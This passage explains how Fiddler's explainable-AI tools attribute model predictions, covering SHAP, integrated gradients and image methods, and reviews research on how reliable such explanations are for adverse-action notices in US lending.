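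Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. Ten evenly spaced steps, each using the slope at its midpoint, give 0.3325 and 0.6650 in this example. Their sum is 0.0025 short of 1, and this gap is a convenient check on the approximation. According to Fiddler's guide, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of features, which makes integrated gradients practical for images and long texts.

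The drawback of integrated gradients is that customers must give Fiddler access to the model's gradient, and some models have no useful one. Tree-based models, which are popular in lending, produce predictions that change in jumps and are flat in between. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would miss the jumps.

### Words and pixels

For text classifiers, such as a model that rates the sentiment of a review, Fiddler showed how much each word raised or lowered the score. Merrick gave the example of a Shapley method that deletes every instance of a word at once, so that a word occurring twice gets a single attribution for both places. Users could edit the text and get a new explanation immediately, so someone who suspected that a certain word lowered the score could delete it and check.

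In April 2021, Fiddler's *Introducing All-Purpose Explainable AI* previewed explanations for models that take both text and tabular data, using a lending model as its example. One screen showed the overall effect of each input, and the user could open the text input to examine it in more detail. Integrated gradients produced these explanations.

For images, the software lays coloured pixels over the picture. Fiddler's *Making Image Explanations Human-Centric* applied integrated gradients to a photograph of an eagle and a magpie, with a plain grey image as the reference input. The model gave "eagle" a probability above 90% and "magpie" less than 1%. Blue pixels raised the probability of the chosen label, red ones lowered it, and white ones had no effect. Adding up the attributions around each bird showed that its pixels counted against the other bird's label.

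If the software fits the colour scale to each map's own smallest and largest attributions, a map with tiny attributions looks as vivid as one with large attributions. Fiddler recommended using the same scale for maps that people will compare, and also showing the minimum, maximum and total of the attributions.

Object detectors are harder to explain because they return a set of labelled boxes instead of one score for the whole image. D-RISE, a method from computer vision research, covers random parts of an image and checks how well the detector still finds a given object. It then maps the regions that matter by averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that left the box and its label largely intact. It needs no gradients, but it must run the detector many times.

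Fiddler combined D-RISE with integrated gradients in a method it called Super Integrated Gradients, or SIG. In a product demonstration, Fiddler said SIG stood for "Segmentation Integrated Gradients" and called the algorithm proprietary. The presenter hoped to write a paper about it but did not say how SIG combines the two methods. On a photo of a tennis court, SIG highlighted the player's arms as well as the racket. In a kitchen scene, the detector was more confident that an object was a knife when other knives hung beside it. The calculation took six seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with the usual ten.

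The product guide says that explanations are available in the interface for tabular and text models, but the demonstration shows a user clicking a light-bulb icon and adjusting an image overlay in the browser. It is therefore unclear how widely customers could use the image screen. In Python, users could request SHAP, Fiddler SHAP, integrated gradients, permutation and the two reset methods. SIG is not on that list. Customers had to write code to add a custom explainer or change how integrated gradients splits a text into pieces.

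### Explanations for people who don't build models

A tornado plot probably wouldn't help a rejected loan applicant. *AI Explains AI*, Martin's article for the chipmaker Nvidia, described banks giving customers reasons such as maxed-out credit cards or a high ratio of debt to income. Fiddler wanted customer service staff to have such reasons at hand when talking to customers. But its screen showed bars and numbers, so someone still had to put the largest into words the customer would understand.

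Fiddler's *the real world impact of models without explainable ai* says the right method depends partly on the audience, from data scientists and model validators to business managers and the people a decision affects. In one example, a job site recommends an internship to a senior employee. The recommendation model may be working properly, but an earlier model may have misread the internship as a vice-president's post. Explaining only the recommendation model would give plausible reasons and miss the error.

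A few customers reportedly showed explanations to other staff. Fiddler announced in 2020 that the job marketplace Hired would use them to show its curators what drove a candidate's assessment, give candidates feedback on their profiles and tell companies why they had received a match. Fiddler's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* says that image explanations helped both mission operators and developers understand models that search sonar data for underwater explosives. In the demonstration, a similar model gave great weight to the acoustic shadow behind an object and mistook a plane wreck for a ship.

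At the financial company Tide, the data science team was only starting to use explanations to answer questions from operations staff, according to Fiddler's *Tide Drives Innovation, Scale, and Savings With AI Observability*. These accounts all come from the vendor, and none includes a test of whether curators or operators understood the explanations correctly.

Research on similar charts gives some reason for doubt. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network on credit data with six features and presented its predictions as decisions on credit card limits. They interviewed nine people about three explanations: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Participants generally answered questions correctly when the explanation contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they often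 answered anyway, based on an assumption they had made up about how the explanation worked.

Users can easily mistake a negative bar in an attribution chart for advice to increase that feature. The bar only compares the applicant's value with the reference, so it doesn't show what a further increase would do. Fiddler's users could check this with the what-if tool on the same screen, if they realised they needed to. But Xuan and colleagues found that access to more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct misreadings. They then built a chatbot that explains why the current chart can't be used to answer the question before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions from both SHAP charts and the curves.

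Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six charts from five tools in a series of studies with 818 people who were not machine-learning experts. The charts included SHAP's waterfall plot and its force plot, which lines up the features' effects along a single bar. Participants had to say whether a model would approve a loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no. They understood charts better when the size of each feature's effect was explicitly stated. This supports showing numbers beside the bars, as Fiddler does.

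The models in these studies were biased, and people who understood them better trusted them less, largely because they noticed the bias. Making a model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, without making the model any less biased. More trust would therefore be weak evidence that Fiddler's what-if screen was working, although Fiddler promoted what-if analysis as a way to build trust in a model.

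No published study seems to have tested how well people understand Fiddler's own screen. Its bars resemble SHAP's charts, but its sliders, percentages and what-if tool could make it easier or harder to use.

Plain text may suit customers better than a chart. One expert in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, suggested replacing the SHAP plot with text for the average consumer. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) tested short narratives that a language model wrote from SHAP values. People who read the narratives answered all three questions about the model's reasoning more accurately than people who saw plots. However, five respondents objected that the narratives made assumptions that might be wrong. A bank that sent such text to customers would have to check that the language model had not added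 reasons that were not in the SHAP values.

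## How well do these explanations hold up when tested?

Fiddler warns in its documentation that feature attributions combine the model's behaviour with characteristics of the data distribution. In the earlier example with a second reference applicant, the attributions changed although the model and the applicant under review did not. So if an attribution changes after a lender refreshes its reference data, an engineer can't tell from the attribution alone whether the model or the other applicants changed.

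According to the guide, SHAP also puts little weight on the model's behaviour very close to the explained input. Fiddler presents this as an advantage, because a model's predictions may be flat there. But it makes SHAP's attributions poorly suited to showing an applicant who narrowly missed approval how small changes would affect the decision.

Two of the properties Fiddler lists conflicted in the hiring example, and each holds under a different way of filling in absent features. Marginal sampling gives zero attribution to a feature with no effect on the prediction, while conditional sampling makes features with mutual information share the credit. Fiddler SHAP and Kernel SHAP use marginal sampling in practice, so users can rely on the first property but not the second. Integrated gradients also gives zero to a feature the model ignores, because the model's slope for that feature is zero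 everywhere.

### The case against Shapley values

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued that both ways of filling in features cause problems. They included Merrick and Taly's method in the criticism.

With conditional sampling, the result depends on which columns are counted as features. With payoffs like those in the earlier income-and-debt example, 0.10 for income alone, 0.30 for debt alone and 0.50 for both, the Shapley values are 0.15 for income and 0.35 for debt. If an exact copy of the debt column is added, either debt column is worth 0.30 by itself and adds nothing once the other is known. Averaging over the six possible orders then gives each of the three columns 0.167. Debt was the main reason before, but each debt column now ties with income, although no prediction has changed.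 Kumar and colleagues pointed out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason if only one of them counted a stand-in for a protected attribute as a separate feature.

Marginal sampling avoids that problem but relies on predictions for unrealistic inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 attack in which Slack and others built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the hybrid inputs Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair.

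Their other mathematical objection is to the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. It suits models that add up separate effects, but they found the results uninformative for some other models. If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction whatever its value. For example, if a model has two features with values of 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though a small increase in the second feature raises the prediction a hundred times as much as the same increase in the first.

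In the human-centred part of their argument, Kumar and colleagues consider what people want from an explanation. Some want to know how to get a better result, and an attribution can mislead them. The paper gives the model $f(x) = 2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the attribution for $x$ is +2. This person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but 2 is already the maximum.

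Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also object to using the average prediction as a baseline, because there may be no real case with that prediction.

Much of this criticism is weaker if an attribution only has to answer a contrastive question, such as why this applicant got 0.70 when that one got 0.20. Equal shares then make sense for the model that multiplies its features, because resetting either feature to zero makes the prediction zero. Kumar and colleagues accept that Merrick and Taly's method allows this reading, and that Shapley values can be useful in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. They reply that someone still has to choose the reference, that the hybrids may still be unrealistic, and that a Shapley value averages over many changes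 and so doesn't correspond to any single action. I think these objections are right, but they apply most to using attributions as advice. The contrastive reading is easier to defend for credit refusals in the United States, because federal rules already describe suitable comparisons.

### What lenders must tell a refused applicant

A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes related duties. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that, under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out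 a factor that was a principal reason, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules discourage listing more than four reasons.

Lenders do not have to use any particular method to choose the reasons. In the interpretation's two examples, the lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. These examples resemble the two comparisons that Merrick and Taly made with the Lending Club data.

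Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the federal guidance that explicitly applied this requirement to complex algorithms has been withdrawn. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the requirement covered lenders using such algorithms and told them to validate methods that only approximate a model. It withdrew the circular and a 2023 follow-up in 2025. A final rule published in April 2026 then removed Regulation B's "effects test", which had covered lending practices that disproportionately harm a protected group even without intent. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the rule did not change the notice requirement, the official interpretation of the notice rules, or the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. In October, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov,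 2026) still described both comparisons as methods for selecting reasons.

### Tools from seven vendors on the same credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested whether commercial tools could supply such reasons. The nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford collaborated on the study. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source tools themselves.

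The vendors' names are masked and their labels change between sections, so a reader can't tell which results are Fiddler's. Only six of the seven companies joined the tests on adverse action notices, so Fiddler may not have been one of them.

The researchers trained models on credit bureau records to predict credit card defaults. Two complex models, a neural network and an XGBoost model (a large set of decision trees), each used 652 features, while two simpler models used 44. The tools had to name four features behind each of 3,000 refusals (predicted default risks above 10%).

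The study measured fidelity, meaning how reliably a tool finds features that matter to the model, in two ways. The first test looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features really explain the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalikes too. The other test changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. On the complex models, the average results were:

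| | SHAP, largest positive attributions | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lookalikes the model would accept | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Refused applicants who then pass | 13% | 3% | 2% |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions around one case. It did much better on the logistic regression, one of the simpler models, where changing its four features reduced the risk by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.07 for the SHAP tools in the table.

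How a tool ranked its SHAP values also mattered. The successful tools listed the features that pushed the risk up the most. Others ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so they could list a feature that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the model would have accepted 24% of the lookalikes. A lender taking reasons from Fiddler's bar chart should ignore long bars that point towards approval.

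Random features are an easy benchmark to beat, so the researchers also compared each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. Changing a feature named by the successful SHAP tools always reduced the risk more than changing its correlate did. For LIME's features, this was true only 56% of the time.

Even the good tools in the study often gave different reasons. On the complex models, two of the successful SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four features, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Much of the disagreement was between near-duplicate features, such as two measures of a customer's monthly balances. Sorting features into 14 broader categories raised the overlap on complex models to 2.25. Lenders usually translate features into broad reasons, but the researchers couldn't test that step because the credit bureau required them to hide some feature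 names.

The usability test checked for a realistic path to approval within a year, which the law does not require. For the XGBoost model, the proposed changes led to approval for 36% of refused applicants on average. One tool reached 98%, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. For 37% of applicants, the path to approval shared no feature with the four reasons for refusal. This supports Kumar and colleagues' warning about using attributions as advice, although the task was hard because many applicants were far above the 10% cut-off and the tools had no information about which features tend to change together.

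No tool was best at every task. The researchers had no known correct answers to check against, so they could compare tools with one another and with simple benchmarks but couldn't show that a tool had found the true reasons. Their models had also gone through less revision than a lender's would.

### Removing the features that tools blame

A lender might also use explanations to find out why a model refuses more people from one racial group, and then remove the features responsible. Blattner and colleagues tested this on models whose inputs did not include applicants' race. The researchers used names and addresses to infer which applicants were likely to be Black or Hispanic, and compared them with non-Hispanic white applicants.

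Some tools found features linked to the gap. The best ones combined a feature's importance to the model and its correlation with group membership. But removing the features the tools identified from the XGBoost model at best narrowed the gap with a large loss of accuracy, and at worst reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. This was probably because hundreds of related features remained and carried much of the same information. Some results were better with other models, including the logistic regression, where the researchers let an automatic procedure choose replacements for the removed features.

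Automated methods that searched for models balancing accuracy and fairness did better. With a cut-off at 20% predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of other applicants. The fairest alternatives from three such methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, but they also approved more people who later defaulted. Correctly identifying what drives a disparity therefore did not by itself provide a good way to reduce it.

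The 2026 rule removed Regulation B's effects test, which had motivated this part of the study. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can use that act to challenge practices for their unequal effects.

### Tests of faithfulness can disagree

The SHAP tools did very well when the researchers looked for similar applicants, but changing the features the tools named got few people approved. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input, can contradict one another, which helps explain how both results can be true.

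Two of these measures apply to an explanation that names a set of features $R$. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the decision, $x^{R}$ the input with only the named features kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with them removed. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning the prediction changes little when only the named features are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning it changes a lot when they are removed. Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.9 for anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent missed payment, and 0.1 for everyone else. An applicant has both, but the notice names only the bankruptcy. Keeping only the bankruptcy leaves the risk at 0.9, so sufficiency is 0, the ideal score. Removing the bankruptcy also leaves the risk at 0.9, because of the missed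 payment, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the explanation fails that test.

A third measure, infidelity, checks whether the attributions predict how the score changes when the inputs do. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The lookalike test in the FinRegLab study resembles a test of sufficiency, and changing the named features resembles a test of comprehensiveness. When a model has hundreds of correlated features, four can be enough to identify applicants it refuses, but many others would still support the refusal if those four improved. The lookalikes also tend to share other weaknesses with the applicant, so the lookalike test partly measures patterns in the data as well as the model's behavior, a mixture that Fiddler warns about.

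Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test of an explanation depends on the claim it is meant to convey. They apply this to Wells Fargo researchers' method for writing adverse action notices, which compares a refused applicant with an approved profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. They argue that the purpose of a notice favours an approved profile close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to treat factors that act jointly.

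In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

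A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's card balance, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it, although correcting that error would help more than fixing either listed factor. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help isn't a complete solution either. In the earlier example, the bankruptcy and the missed payment would both score zero, because either one is enough for a refusal.

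### Different references, different reasons

A lender that compares refused applicants only with people who narrowly passed still has to choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov measured the effect of this choice in simulated credit records. They trained a model made of decision trees, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and grouped the features into six factors, such as missed payments and revolving credit (mostly credit cards). They then calculated Shapley values for refused applicants against 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them as most similar to the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants.

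They illustrate this with an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available revolving credit:

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| References with an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution of missed payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
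| Total difference to explain | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The attributions are in log-odds, and the four other factors make up the rest of each total. Compared with the random group, the applicant's credit use was ordinary and the missed payment stood out. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so credit use became the main difference. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32% figure is for all the refused applicants they examined.

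Both groups had narrowly passed, and the Shapley calculation fully accounts for the difference in each case. Regulation B gives the example of comparing applicants with the average near the passing score, which seems closer to using the random group, but it allows other methods. Fiddler SHAP keeps a separate result for each reference, so a lender could check whether the leading reason depends on the choice of group before sending a notice.

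A more accurate model would not remove the problem. Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated data, so they could repeat the calculation with the true formula for default risk instead of the trained model. With the same references, the leading reason was the same for 93% of refused applicants.
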